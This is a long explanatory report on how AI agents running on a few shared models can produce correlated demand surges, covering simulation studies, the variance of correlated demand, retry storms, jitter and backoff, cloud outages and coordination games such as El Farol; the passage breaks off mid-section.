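# Demand surges from AI agents that act on the same signal

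## Why agents built on one model can all act at once

People are starting to let AI agents buy, book, invest and move money for them, and a handful of models power most of these agents. If many agents see the same price, headline or opening time, they may all respond at once and ask a shop, a power grid or a bank for more than it can supply. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a small version of this in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Sixteen agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, had one computing job each. Server A could take six jobs a round and server B could take two. The agents could not talk to each other, but they all read the same reports on what the servers could handle and how many requests had come in the round before. In the first round all sixteen chose A, which took six jobs and turned ten away. Those ten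 moved to B, which took two while A went unused. The remaining eight went back to A. This happened in all twelve groups. They needed four rounds to finish the sixteen jobs, when two would have been enough if the agents had split up. When the researchers hid the request counts, the rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

Each of the sixteen stands in for a *delegated agent*: software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as buying or transferring money, on behalf of one user. The reports they read are a *common signal*, which is anything many agents observe at the same moment, such as a price, a news item, a deadline or an opening time. *Capacity* is the amount of demand a system can serve in a given time, here eight jobs a round. A *correlated demand surge* is a jump in requests, orders or withdrawals caused by many agents making similar decisions without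 agreeing to. The sixteen made no agreement, and each had instructions to finish its own job and no goal for the group.

### Where the likeness comes from

Delegated agents can make similar decisions because they run on the same model, have similar instructions, read the same data, or are triggered at the same time. These causes tend to occur together, which makes it easy to mistakenly attribute the whole effect to the model.

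Sharing a model does account for some of the tendency to act at once. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and sixteen language models to name, for example, a letter of the alphabet or a city. When any valid answer earned the reward, two separate copies of a model gave the same answer substantially more often than two people did, for all sixteen models. The researchers then paid subjects to answer *differently* from their partner. Two people still matched 4% of the time, and two copies of one model matched 27% of the time. The models' written reasoning often correctly identified the need for an obscure answer, but two copies presumably tend to produce the same one. Raising the temperature (the setting for how much chance enters a model's output) reduced the matching, but two copies still matched more often than two people.

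Another experiment by the Tokyo group that ran the server simulation shows most clearly how much the shared data adds. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) put agents in groups of four and asked each to take part or stay out, with the goal of having a third of the group take part. The prompt also included an irrelevant identifier, a long random number. When each agent had its own identifier, groups running on GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as well as independent random draws would. When all four saw the same identifier, 91% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of Gemini 3.8 Flash groups were unanimous, compared with the 19% and 22% that independent choice would give. The average rate of taking part did not change.

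The agents behaved as if they treated the identifier as a random number, taking part if it was less than one third of the largest possible value. Four agents that apply this rule to the same identifier make the same choice. Adding an instruction to choose at random and independently of the others made unanimous groups less common, but 61% and 69% of groups were still unanimous. With no identifier in the prompt, four copies of GPT-6 Sol reading identical text were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected by chance. So in this task, sharing a model and a prompt was not enough to make agents act alike unless the prompt contained a detail that the model could turn into a decision.

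Data format affects whether agents act together, separately from their instructions. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents on a circle chose to advance, stay or move back after reading where the others stood. GPT agents synchronized in every population when the software described those positions with numerical summaries, and in none when it used histograms. Claude agents did the reverse at the stronger of two settings for how tightly the rules tied each agent to the others. A developer who picks a format for convenience may unknowingly determine whether many agents act together.

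Agents with quite different opinions can still act at once if they all run their checks at nine in the morning. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulated investment agents, keeping their opinions and risk rules fixed and varying only their working routine. One set checked risk daily, traded immediately and became more active after large market moves. The other reviewed each client about once a month, on staggered dates. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the first set pushed prices down 1.47 to 1.90 times as far as the second. Spreading clients over more model providers made almost no difference to market-wide selling. The simulation relied on assumed trading rules, but its results suggest that using a variety of models won't prevent every surge.

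### How few models serve most users

*Monoculture* means that many decision-makers depend on one model or a few similar ones. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all of them rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Nine of the 30 let the customer choose between providers. Apart from the makers of those three families, only Chinese developers ran their own models.

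Market shares among ordinary users vary widely depending on what is counted. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) cites estimates by the web analytics firm Similarweb that ChatGPT received 56.6% of October's visits to the seven largest chatbot sites, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%, a combined 93%. The firm Graphite estimates that ChatGPT alone had more than 81% of web and app sessions across six services in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) measures the visits that chatbots send to other websites, and puts ChatGPT's share at 76.85% for April. By September that share was 80.5%, the figure Kohli uses. Among businesses that pay for direct access to models, the largest provider had 40% of spending in December 2025 and the top three had 88%.

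The chance that two users picked at random have the same provider is the sum of the squares of the providers' shares. It is about two in three on the Statcounter shares for September, about two in five on the Similarweb shares, and a little over one in four among businesses. These figures don't measure delegated agents directly, since most of the data counts people talking to a chatbot. Provider shares may also differ from model shares, because a brand may offer several models or use the same model as other brands.

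### What a small correlation does to total demand

Suppose N agents each act with probability p, and total demand A is the number of agents that act. The average of A is Np, whether or not the agents act independently.

The spread around that average is another matter. A single decision has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the sum is the N separate variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of different agents, and there are N(N − 1) such pairs. *Pairwise correlation*, r, measures how far two agents' decisions move together, from 0 for independent decisions to 1 for identical ones. It equals the covariance of two decisions divided by the variance of one, so each pair contributes r·p(1 − p). Adding everything up, as Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, do, gives

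Var(A) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The factor N − 1 does the damage, because it multiplies even a very small r by the size of the crowd.

If 10,000 agents each act with probability 0.1, average demand is 1,000 requests. If the agents are independent, the variance is 900 and the standard deviation is 30. A system with capacity for 1,100 requests then has more than three standard deviations of room above the average, and it is overloaded about once in two thousand occasions. If r is instead 0.01, a correlation too small to notice by watching two agents, the bracket becomes 1 + 9,999 × 0.01, or about 101, and the standard deviation rises to about 300. Average demand is still 1,000, but capacity is now only a third of a standard deviation above it, and a normal approximation puts the chance of overload at 37%. The operator would need capacity for about 2,000 requests to make overload as rare as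 before.

A common signal can produce this even if the news only moves every agent's probability of acting up to 13% on some days and down to 7% on others. With r at 0.01 and p at 0.1, the standard deviation of demand stays near 30% of the average however many agents join. If the agents were independent, the standard deviation would grow only with the square root of N, so swings would shrink relative to the total, and operators of large systems have long relied on that.

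The normal approximation may be unreliable here because r fixes the variance of A but not the shape of its distribution. An operator who knows only r therefore can't tell whether to prepare for small overloads or for rare, very large ones. For example, r is also 0.01 if the agents act independently except that, about once in 900 occasions, all 10,000 act together. Overloads are then rare, but demand reaches nine times capacity when they occur. In the first version, overloads exceed capacity by only about 200 requests on average.

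The group task with the shared identifier gives one estimate of r. Sharing the identifier multiplied the variance of the participating fraction by roughly 3.5 to 3.8, which for groups of four implies an r of about 0.8 to 0.9. That set-up is extreme, and r should be lower for delegated agents with different users and budgets. For investment agents, Kohli attempts to estimate how many *independent* deciders would vary as much as the whole crowd does. That number is 99 for the 10,000 agents above. For the market opinions of investment agents, with providers at September's consumer market shares, it is about 2.0, however many clients the agents serve. An even spread over many providers would raise it only to 3.5, because models from different companies also tend toward the same opinions. The estimate assumes that 40% of the variation in opinion comes from the client's own circumstances, and it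 changes a lot with that assumption.

### Crowds that should spread out and crowds that run

Whether acting alike harms the agents themselves depends on the situation. In a *congestion case*, each agent does better by acting when the others do not. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) uses two identical roads on which a trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of drivers on that road. If 47 of 50 agents pick one road, each of them takes 95 minutes, and any one of them could cut that to 26 by switching alone. In a *run case*, each agent has more reason to act the more the others act. A bank that has lent out most of its deposits cannot repay everyone at once, so a depositor who sees others withdraw has reason to withdraw quickly, and an agent managing the deposit could withdraw it faster than the depositor could.

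A remedy for congestion can be useless in a bank run. The standard treatment for congestion is a *randomised delay*, or jitter: a random wait added before an action so that many actors do not act at the same instant. An agent loses little by waiting, because the harm would have come from the queue. In a bank run, a delay only determines who gets paid. The bank is still short of money, so every agent gains by skipping its wait. Removing the reason to run, for instance by guaranteeing deposits, does help. So does a *circuit breaker*, a rule that halts or slows trading or traffic once a threshold is crossed. In a ticket sale, a halt might only leave the same crowd waiting for the reopening.

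Copies of one model look badly suited to both runs and congestion. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded subjects for giving the same answer as their partner, copies of a model managed it 72% of the time and people 31%. A run rewards agents for acting alike, while congestion calls for spreading out, which people did better. Naming cities is very different from withdrawing savings, so these percentages suggest at most the direction of the difference.

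A surge can also change the signal that set it off. Suppose bad news lowers a share price by 1%, and agents respond to each 1% fall by selling enough to lower the price by a further k%. That fall triggers another, and the total is 1 + k + k² + …, or 1/(1 − k) per cent if k is below 1. The total fall is twice the original at k = 0.5, five times at 0.8 and twenty times at 0.95. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and something outside the loop has to stop the fall. Kohli, who gives this formula, points out that k rises with the share of the market such agents manage. In the full simulation, the cascades stopped on their own because each additional sale moved the price less than the one before.

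In a congestion case, the loop tends to make agents move back and forth between options instead. In the road experiment, one group of 50 agents received no public report and saw only their own recent travel times. They first split 21:29 between the two roads, then 29:21. Next, all 29 agents on the slower road switched while 19 of the other 21 stayed, making the split 2:48. Groups in this condition kept swinging between the roads, and their trips averaged 96 minutes, compared with 60 for an even split.

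Much writing on AI and finance calls all of this herding. Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned in 2023 that AI "could promote herding" because market participants would get the same signal from a base model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for agents of different firms that converge on similar strategies without collaborating. In the stricter sense, *herding* means following others even when one's own information points elsewhere, as when a diner passes over the restaurant a friend recommended because the one next door is full. Agents that act alike because they share a model or signal don't have to know that the others exist. The four agents with one identifier did not see each other's choices, and the ten that moved to server B were moving away from the crowd.

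Hiding what others have done would break up a true herd, because the followers would have nobody to follow. It would not have helped the four agents that shared one identifier. Giving each agent its own number did help, and Ezaki and colleagues found the same in a later test with the two servers. When agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite were given distinct numbers instead of identical ones, with no instruction on how to use them, they spread their requests over both servers and got more jobs done, although the overall share of agents choosing each server barely changed.

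## Computer systems swamped by simultaneous requests

People who run servers have long dealt with correlated demand surges. One common form is the *thundering herd*, in which many programs wake at the same moment and compete for something that can serve only a few of them. They may all have been waiting for a failed server to come back, or have a job set for midnight. Programs can also synchronize without a common signal. *Jitter* (Brooker, 2015) describes a simulation by Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson in which systems sending periodic messages over a network started out unsynchronized and gradually began sending them at the same time.

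Software built on language models can also overload a system with simultaneous requests. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, ran 100 conversations at once and simulated an outage at the company supplying the model. Their software moved the conversations to a second supplier, which had a strict limit on requests, and retried at fixed intervals whenever that supplier refused. The retries alone kept traffic over the limit, so the second supplier remained unavailable. Longer, partly random waits between retries solved the problem.

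### Why waits climb near full load

In a simple queue, the arrival rate, λ, is the average number of requests that come in per second. The service rate, μ, is the number the server can complete per second, which is its capacity. The ratio λ/μ is the *utilization*. If it stays above 1, the queue keeps growing. Even when it is below 1, some requests still have to wait, because requests sometimes arrive in clumps and some take longer than others.

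In the standard textbook model, requests arrive at random and the server handles them one at a time, each taking a random time that averages 1/μ seconds. A new request finds L others in the system on average, so its own average time there is W = (L + 1)/μ. L also equals λW: if 500 requests arrive per second and each stays for two milliseconds, there is one in the system on average. Combining the two equations gives

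W = 1/(μ − λ)

For a server that handles 1,000 requests a second, the average time is 2 milliseconds at 500 arrivals a second, 10 milliseconds at 900, 100 milliseconds at 990 and one second at 999. The average time doubles each time the spare capacity, μ − λ, halves, because the server has only its spare capacity to clear a clump of requests.

### Sixty thousand calls at nine o'clock

Suppose 60,000 delegated agents call this server at 9:00:00, perhaps because their users all asked for a price check at nine. The server needs 60 seconds to answer them, so the last agent waits a minute and the average wait is half a minute. If nothing else happens, the queue is empty at 9:01:00.

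Most programs set a shorter timeout, because a waiting request ties up memory and connections. Suppose each agent gives up on a request after ten seconds and immediately sends it again, up to three times. By 9:00:10 the server has answered 10,000 agents. The other 50,000 now send a second request, which joins the back of the queue. The server works through their first requests until 9:01:00, although nobody is waiting for those answers, and by then the agents have abandoned their retries too. All 50,000 give up at 9:00:40 without an answer, and the server is busy with abandoned requests until 9:03:30.

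The overload is worse if the server also has ordinary customers. Suppose they send 500 requests a second, half of what the server can handle. While the queue is longer than ten seconds, each customer times out and sends four requests instead of one. That makes 2,000 requests a second, twice the server's capacity, so the queue keeps growing even after all 60,000 agents have left. With three retries, ordinary traffic above 250 requests a second is enough to keep the server overloaded.

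In a *metastable failure*, a system stays overloaded after the trigger has gone. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 9.5, with a nine-second timeout and three retries. Arrivals rose to 20 a second for 200 seconds and then returned to normal, but ten minutes later the queue was still full. Retries kept it full; without them, a queue drains whenever arrivals are below the service rate. Cutting arrivals to 8 a second brought a quick recovery, because the queue held only about ten seconds' work and a small cut could bring waits back under the timeout.

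In *RetryGuard*, Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues (2025) tested a program on Amazon's cloud that wrote to a database. Both the program and the database could add capacity automatically, but the database did so with a lag. When the researchers raised the request rate by 200%, the database took nearly 20 minutes to settle, and the program's average running time rose by as much as 2,000%. When they repeated the test with retries switched off, the excess delays disappeared.

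Suppose each of the 60,000 agents instead waits a random time of up to two minutes before its first call. About 500 requests then arrive per second, with a standard deviation of about 22, so it is practically impossible for more than 1,000 to arrive in one second. The average response takes 2 milliseconds, and no agent times out.

When the calls are spread over two minutes, the average agent gets its answer at about 9:01:00, half a minute later than in a queue without timeouts. But the agents now wait before they call, so the waiting can't set off retries. A shorter spread also works. If the agents spread their calls over 70 seconds, about 857 arrive per second and the average response takes 7 milliseconds.

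Ordinary code should choose each agent's delay separately and at random. If the model chooses the delays, many copies might pick the same one, much as groups of four agents tended to make the same choice when they read the same identifier.

### Backoff, jitter, token buckets and load shedding

Agents whose requests have failed need a rule for when to retry. The usual rule is *exponential backoff*, which doubles the wait after each failure, for example from one second to two and then four, usually up to some maximum. The Cooperative Computing Lab's *Exponential Backoff in Distributed Systems* shows that when many clients submitted jobs to one queue and retried at fixed intervals, throughput fell to zero beyond about 400 clients. Throughput stayed high when they used a method borrowed from Ethernet networks that includes exponential backoff. However, recovery from a failure takes about twice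 as long, because a client whose wait has grown to a minute may not retry until a minute after the server is back.

Backoff alone leaves the clients synchronized. The 50,000 agents that time out at 9:00:10 all wait one second and retry at 9:00:11. If they keep doubling the wait and never give up, the waves of retries come further apart, but each still contains 50,000 requests. Even with no other traffic, the server spends so long on abandoned requests that no other agent gets an answer in time until 9:10:01.

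Jitter breaks up the waves. In the version known as *full jitter*, the program computes the backoff time as before and then waits for a random time between zero and that value:

wait = random(0, min(cap, base × 2^attempt))

Here "base" is the first backoff time, "cap" is the maximum and "attempt" counts the failures so far, starting from 0. When the backoff time reaches 64 seconds, 50,000 agents without jitter all retry at the same instant. With full jitter, about 780 retry per second, which the server can handle. However, full jitter can give a client a wait close to zero. A variant called equal jitter avoids this by keeping half the backoff time fixed and randomizing the other half.

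The usual evidence for jitter is a simulation that Brooker published for Amazon in 2015, in which many clients try to change the same database row at once. When their changes collide, only one succeeds and the rest have to retry. *The default jitter* reports that exponential backoff with full jitter took about 2.5 times as long as retrying without any backoff, but sent the database only about a third as many requests. Brooker called backoff without jitter "the clear loser", as quoted in Redisson's *Exponential Backoff and Jitter in Java*.

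Programmers still often leave out jitter. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) examined 113 retry settings in the production code of 23 open-source Python projects. Only one setting randomized its delay, and 31% retried with no delay at all. The sample is small and uneven (one project supplied 23 of the settings), but the gap between advice and practice is large.

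Backoff and jitter only postpone requests. In *What is Backoff For?* (2022), Brooker argues that they help with a spike that lasts about as long as clients are willing to wait, but that in a longer overload, the server has to receive less work. Backoff reduces the work when a fixed group of programs each finish one request before starting the next, because longer waits mean fewer requests. It doesn't when the requests come from a million website visitors who each come once a day, since they will still send a million requests. Delegated agents could be of either kind. An agent that repeatedly checks a price sends fewer requests when it slows down, while a million agents with one purchase each still have a million purchases to make.

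Retries can do harm when a failure lasts. Mehan and Saluja simulated five services in a chain, with 60% of requests failing at three of them. Without retries, 55.4% of requests succeeded. With up to three retries, including backoff and jitter, only 41.5% did, because retries, many of which had no chance of succeeding, took places in the queue from new requests. A circuit breaker that cut off calls for 30 seconds once half of them failed brought the success rate back to within about a percentage point of the rate without retries. Retries also multiply when every service in a chain makes its own. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* gives the example of five layers that each try three times, which can send a failing database 3⁵ = 243 times its normal load.

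A *token bucket* limits how many requests a system accepts. The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens per second. Each request uses one token, and the system refuses requests when the bucket is empty, so it accepts at most b + rt requests in any t seconds. Amazon's software development kit has used a token bucket to limit retries since 2016. A client can retry freely while it has tokens, and after that only at a fixed rate.

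The same device can limit the rate at which the server admits requests. With b = 5,000 and r = 1,000, the server in the example would admit 5,000 of the 60,000 agents at once and then 1,000 a second, so no admitted agent would wait much more than five seconds. A separate rate limit for each agent would not reduce the first wave, because every agent makes only one call.

*Load shedding* means refusing work that the system can't finish in time instead of queueing it. The server could accept just under 10,000 requests at 9:00:00, about ten seconds' work, and refuse the rest immediately. Every accepted request would then get an answer before its timeout. If the other 50,000 agents retried at random times over the next two minutes, about 417 requests would arrive per second, and all the agents would have answers by shortly after 9:02. Load shedding avoids the abandoned requests that caused most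 of the trouble, but it works only if refusing a request takes the server far less work than answering one.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, describes a failure of this kind in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, a software fault in AWS's northern Virginia region wiped the address record of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Engineers had restored the record by 2:25 a.m., but EC2, which rents out virtual machines, did not fully recover until 1:50 p.m., more than eleven hours later.

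Much of the early delay came from a system that manages EC2's physical servers. It holds a *lease* on each server, which it has to confirm every few minutes using the DynamoDB database. EC2 can start new virtual machines only on servers with an active lease. The leases had run out gradually over the two and a half hours of the database failure, but the system began renewing all of them as soon as the database was back. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

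Engineers had no established procedure for recovering. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other measures, they throttled incoming work and began restarting the machines that ran the lease system. The restarts emptied the queues, much as load shedding would have, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again. By then a backlog of network settings for new virtual machines had built up in another system, which took until 10:36 a.m. to return to normal. AWS says it will improve that system's limits on incoming work by tying them to the length of the queue.

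*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) classifies such failures by whether the initial shock and the loop that follows add load or reduce capacity. The shock from the 60,000 calls at nine o'clock added load, while the one at AWS reduced capacity, but the loop of timeouts and retries was the same in both cases.

AWS doesn't say whether jitter would have helped. When Google's systems restarted during an outage of its cloud in June 2025, they caused a "herd effect" that overloaded the infrastructure they relied on. Google said the software lacked "the appropriate randomized exponential backoff". That part of the incident took another two hours and 40 minutes to resolve, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

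### AI agents that run on a schedule

Neither company blamed AI agents for these outages. But users can now tell an agent to repeat a task every hour or every morning, and people tend to pick round times. GitHub's *Fuzzy Schedule Time Syntax Specification*, written for AI agents' automated work on the code-hosting site, says that developers commonly choose midnight or the top of the hour, concentrating the load. If a developer asks for "daily" instead, the software assigns that job its own time, such as 5:43 a.m.

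Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also starts most recurring tasks late on purpose. Anthropic says this keeps many sessions from calling its servers at the same moment. The delay can be up to half the time between runs, with a maximum of 30 minutes. In March 2026 the limits were 10% and 15 minutes, according to *Claude Code Deep Dive* (2026), so the longest possible delay for an hourly task has risen from six minutes to 30. OpenClaw, another agent program, spreads recurring jobs set for the top of the hour over as much as five minutes. But it runs a job set for 7:00 each day exactly on time, so many users' 7:00 jobs could still coincide.

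In all three programs, each job keeps the same offset from run to run. Amazon does the same with its own scheduled work, because an overload that recurs in a regular pattern is easier to trace than a random one.

These precautions suggest that the companies expect spikes, or have already had them, but none of the documents gives their size. The best available data on agent traffic come from *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 11.7 million requests that a large agent platform handled over two weeks. Automatic triggers started 35.8% of tasks, and these tasks were spread more evenly over the day than the ones users started, which at first seems to be evidence against spikes.

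However, tasks spread evenly over the day can still be heavily bunched within each hour. Most of the recurring tasks in Zheng and colleagues' data belonged to groups that typically ran at least every 30 minutes. If all of those ran exactly on the hour and half hour, hourly totals would be flat, but the servers would still face 48 spikes a day. The Amazon Builders' Library warns that such spikes can be very short and that aggregated figures often hide them. Counts of agent-started tasks by the minute or second would show whether this happens, but Zheng and colleagues don't report them.

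There is better evidence that agents add to the total load. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* reports that GitHub began a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 had concluded that it needed to prepare for 30 times its current scale. Such growth uses up spare capacity, which makes any synchronized spike more dangerous. Retries also remain a problem there. In its availability report for August, GitHub (2026) says it has improved retry policies that made incidents worse.

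### Why a short delay is cheap here

Jitter is easy to apply to most of this traffic because the results are about as useful a few minutes later. A price check or a summary of overnight email rarely has to start at 9:00:00, and the server's capacity renews every second, so an agent that arrives late still has as much available to it. The party that adds the delay often benefits directly. Anthropic's scheduler protects servers that Anthropic itself runs, and Amazon found that it needed less server capacity for the same work when it worked with clients to stagger their regular jobs.

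Claude Code makes an exception for tasks that run every five minutes. It starts them 15 seconds early rather than delaying them, because the stored copy of the prompt that makes the next run cheaper may expire after five minutes. Users who need a single task to run at an exact time can also avoid the shift by choosing a minute other than the hour or half hour.

The delay does much more harm when agents compete for something that runs out. Most car chargers can start a few minutes late, and the law in some places requires them to, but someone who waits two minutes to buy a concert ticket may find that the seats are gone. Ticket sellers therefore can't count on buyers to wait voluntarily, and many put them in a virtual waiting room.

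## Language models deciding whether to use a crowded resource

A random wait helps when an agent can do its job a few minutes later. When the resource is useful only now, each agent has to decide whether to try for it without knowing how many others will. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) illustrates this decision with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. In the example, 100 people decide each week whether to go. They enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 come, and they can base their decision only on attendance in past weeks.

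When everyone shares a forecast here, they act on it and make it wrong. "If all believe few will go, all will go," Arthur wrote. Suppose 20 out of 100 people came last week. If everyone expects 20 again, all 100 go. The next week they all expect 100, so nobody goes, and the week after that they all expect nobody, so all 100 go.

In Arthur's simulation of bar attendance, each person had a random selection of forecasting rules and followed whichever had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept changing but averaged 60 because people had different rules, so when some expected a crowd, others expected a quiet night. If everyone in the simulation had the same set of rules, they would all make the same forecast, and the bar would be either full or empty. AI agents that run on the same model and read the same attendance figures could come close to this all-or-nothing attendance.

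The *minority game* is a simpler version of the problem. An odd number of players choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, simulated it in 1997 with 1,001 players who remembered only which side had won recent rounds. At most 500 players can win a round, and fewer win when the split is more uneven. In one version, the program regularly replaced the worst player with a copy of the best. When it sometimes changed one of the copy's strategies, the splits became more even over time. When the copies were exact, the players eventually all became clones of one successful player, and the result was "tremendous waste". *Shedding light on El Farol* (Challet, Marsili and Ottino, 2004) shows that results from the minority game also apply to the bar problem.

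### Three or four agents with room for one or two

Mori and Johnson tested language models on the bar problem in 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds. In each round, three or four agents separately decided whether to request one unit from a system with capacity C, which was one or two units. If A is the number of requests, an agent's payoff was:

- +1 if it made a request and A ≤ C
- +1 if it stayed away and A > C
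- −1 otherwise

Each agent's prompt included the bar's capacity, the size of the group and the attendance in the last five to ten rounds. It instructed the agent to earn as much as possible over many rounds and assigned it one of six personalities: neutral, risk-averse, contrarian, trend-follower, optimist or pessimist. Optimists, for example, were instructed to expect that the bar would not be too crowded. The agents could not communicate, and they were not told that the other players were language models.

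With four agents and capacity for two, the smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the system in 53.8% of rounds. The larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did so in 72.5%.

Mori and Johnson compare these rates with those of agents that each independently make a request with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N is the number of agents, so that average demand equals capacity. With three agents and capacity for one, the probability is 1/3. Nobody makes a request in (2/3)³ = 8/27 of rounds, and exactly one agent does in 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 12/27. The remaining 7/27, or 25.9%, are overloads. With four agents and capacity for two, the probability is 1/2, so all 16 combinations are equally likely. Three agents make requests in four of them and all four agents do in one, so the overload rate is 5/16, or 31.25%. Even the smaller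 models did badly by this standard. Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models overload the system more because they reason alike.

### What self-interested agents would do

A planner might have every agent make a request with probability C/N, the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents. But the agents were told to earn points for themselves, and when they all follow this rule, each can earn more by making requests more often. Suppose there are four agents and capacity for two, and three of the agents flip coins to decide whether to make a request. If the fourth makes a request, it wins when at most one of the others does too, which happens half the time. If it stays away, it wins only when all three others make requests, which happens one time in eight.

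A fairer standard for such agents is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behavior. In the symmetric equilibrium, every agent makes a request with the same probability p, and requesting and staying away win equally often. Let K be the number of other agents that make requests. Requesting wins if K is at most C − 1, and staying away wins if K is at least C + 1. (If K equals C, the agent loses either way.) So the equilibrium requires

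P(K ≤ C − 1) = P(K ≥ C + 1)

With three agents and capacity for one, this becomes (1 − p)² = p², so p = 1/2. Two or three agents then make requests in half of all rounds. With four agents and capacity for two, the condition is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

which simplifies to p³ − 3p² + 1 = 0 and gives p ≈ 0.653. The overload rate is 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, or about 57%.

| Agents and capacity | Random choice at C/N | Symmetric equilibrium | Language models |
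|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, capacity 1 | 25.9% | 50% | 25% to 89%, depending on personality |
| 4 agents, capacity 2 | 31.25% | about 57% | 53.8% (smaller), 72.5% (larger) |

The smaller models therefore did about as well as self-interested players would, and only the larger ones did clearly worse. Most of the gap between the smaller models and the planner's figure comes from the payoff rule, which gives an agent the same penalty for staying away from an uncrowded system as for joining an overloaded one.

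The game has other equilibria besides the symmetric one. In one, three of the four agents always make a request and the fourth never does. The system is overloaded in every round, but none of the three would gain by staying away alone. The system is never overloaded in another equilibrium, where two agents always make requests and two never do. A high overload rate therefore doesn't prove that the agents were playing badly.

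The comparison between larger and smaller models is also weak. The runs differed in personalities and in how the researchers added randomness, as well as in model size. Mori and Johnson give no margins of error, but over 100 independent rounds, chance alone would typically move the overload rate by about five percentage points. In groups of three larger-model agents that shared a personality, the overload rate was 25% for risk-averse agents, 70% for contrarians, 81% for trend-followers and 89% for optimists, so a few more optimists in one set of runs could produce a large difference. Most of these models are also well out of date now.

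Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. With four agents and capacity for two, every overload involves at least three agents, so an overload rate of 72.5% means the average agent takes part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with large models in a category whose members took part in overloads in only 20.6% of rounds on average. The two figures presumably come from different runs, which would mean the larger models' results varied widely.

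### Requesting too often or moving together

A high overload rate doesn't show that agents act in unison, because four independent agents that each make a request 74% of the time would overload the system in about 72.5% of rounds.

Mori and Johnson calculated a diversity score from the correlations between agents' choices. For a group of three, it runs from 1 if the choices are perfectly correlated to 3 if they are uncorrelated. The four groups whose members shared a personality scored between 2.88 and 2.98, while three agents flipping coins scored 2.80. The language models' choices were no more correlated than coin flips. The optimists overloaded the system because each made requests in most rounds.

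Mori and Johnson point out that a high score doesn't mean that agents are usefully diverse, since agents can make requests nearly every time and the few times they don't can still be uncorrelated. This matters when choosing a remedy. Reducing correlation does little when each agent makes too many requests, because average demand is already above capacity.

The paper's title includes the word "tribalism", but the agents could not form alliances. Its three "tribes" are categories that a statistical procedure produced by sorting 154 agents by behavior. Agents in the largest tribe (48% of the total) made requests in about 85% of rounds on average. Those in the smallest (25%) made requests in 20% of rounds on average, and their longest stretch without getting a unit averaged 73.5 rounds.

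### Larger groups

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) also reports a follow-up with seven agents and capacities from one to six. When the capacity was one, the most elaborate agents overloaded the system 91.5% of the time. The rate would be 26% if each agent independently chose to use the resource with probability C/N (capacity divided by the number of agents), and 37% at the symmetric equilibrium. Both are far below 91.5%, so the choice of standard makes little difference here. When capacity was more than about half the number of agents, diverse agents that adapted to results did better than independent choice.

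This experiment is less relevant to delegated agents than its title suggests. The models were tiny, old ones such as GPT-2, and they only predicted the next attendance figure. Separate code, which was given the capacity, turned each prediction into a probability of making a request. The researcher also programmed how the most elaborate agents formed groups. Johnson recommends identical, cheap software for seven electric cars that share two charging stations, but the identical agents in that comparison made independent random choices. Identical software that reacts to a common signal could do much worse.

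As groups grow, how often they exceed capacity becomes a poor measure of whether their members act alike. If Arthur's 100 people each went with probability 0.6, more than 60 would come in 46% of weeks. With Mori and Johnson's payoffs, the symmetric equilibrium would raise this only to about 51%. In both cases, attendance would usually be within about five people of the average. If everyone made the same choice, either all 100 people would come or none would, so the size of the swings in attendance is a much clearer measure.

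Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) measured those swings in *Crowded at the Frontier*, using a minority game with 11 agents. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All of them saw which side had won each of the last three rounds. This game is a cleaner test than Mori and Johnson's because flipping a coin is both the symmetric equilibrium and a sensible choice for a planner.

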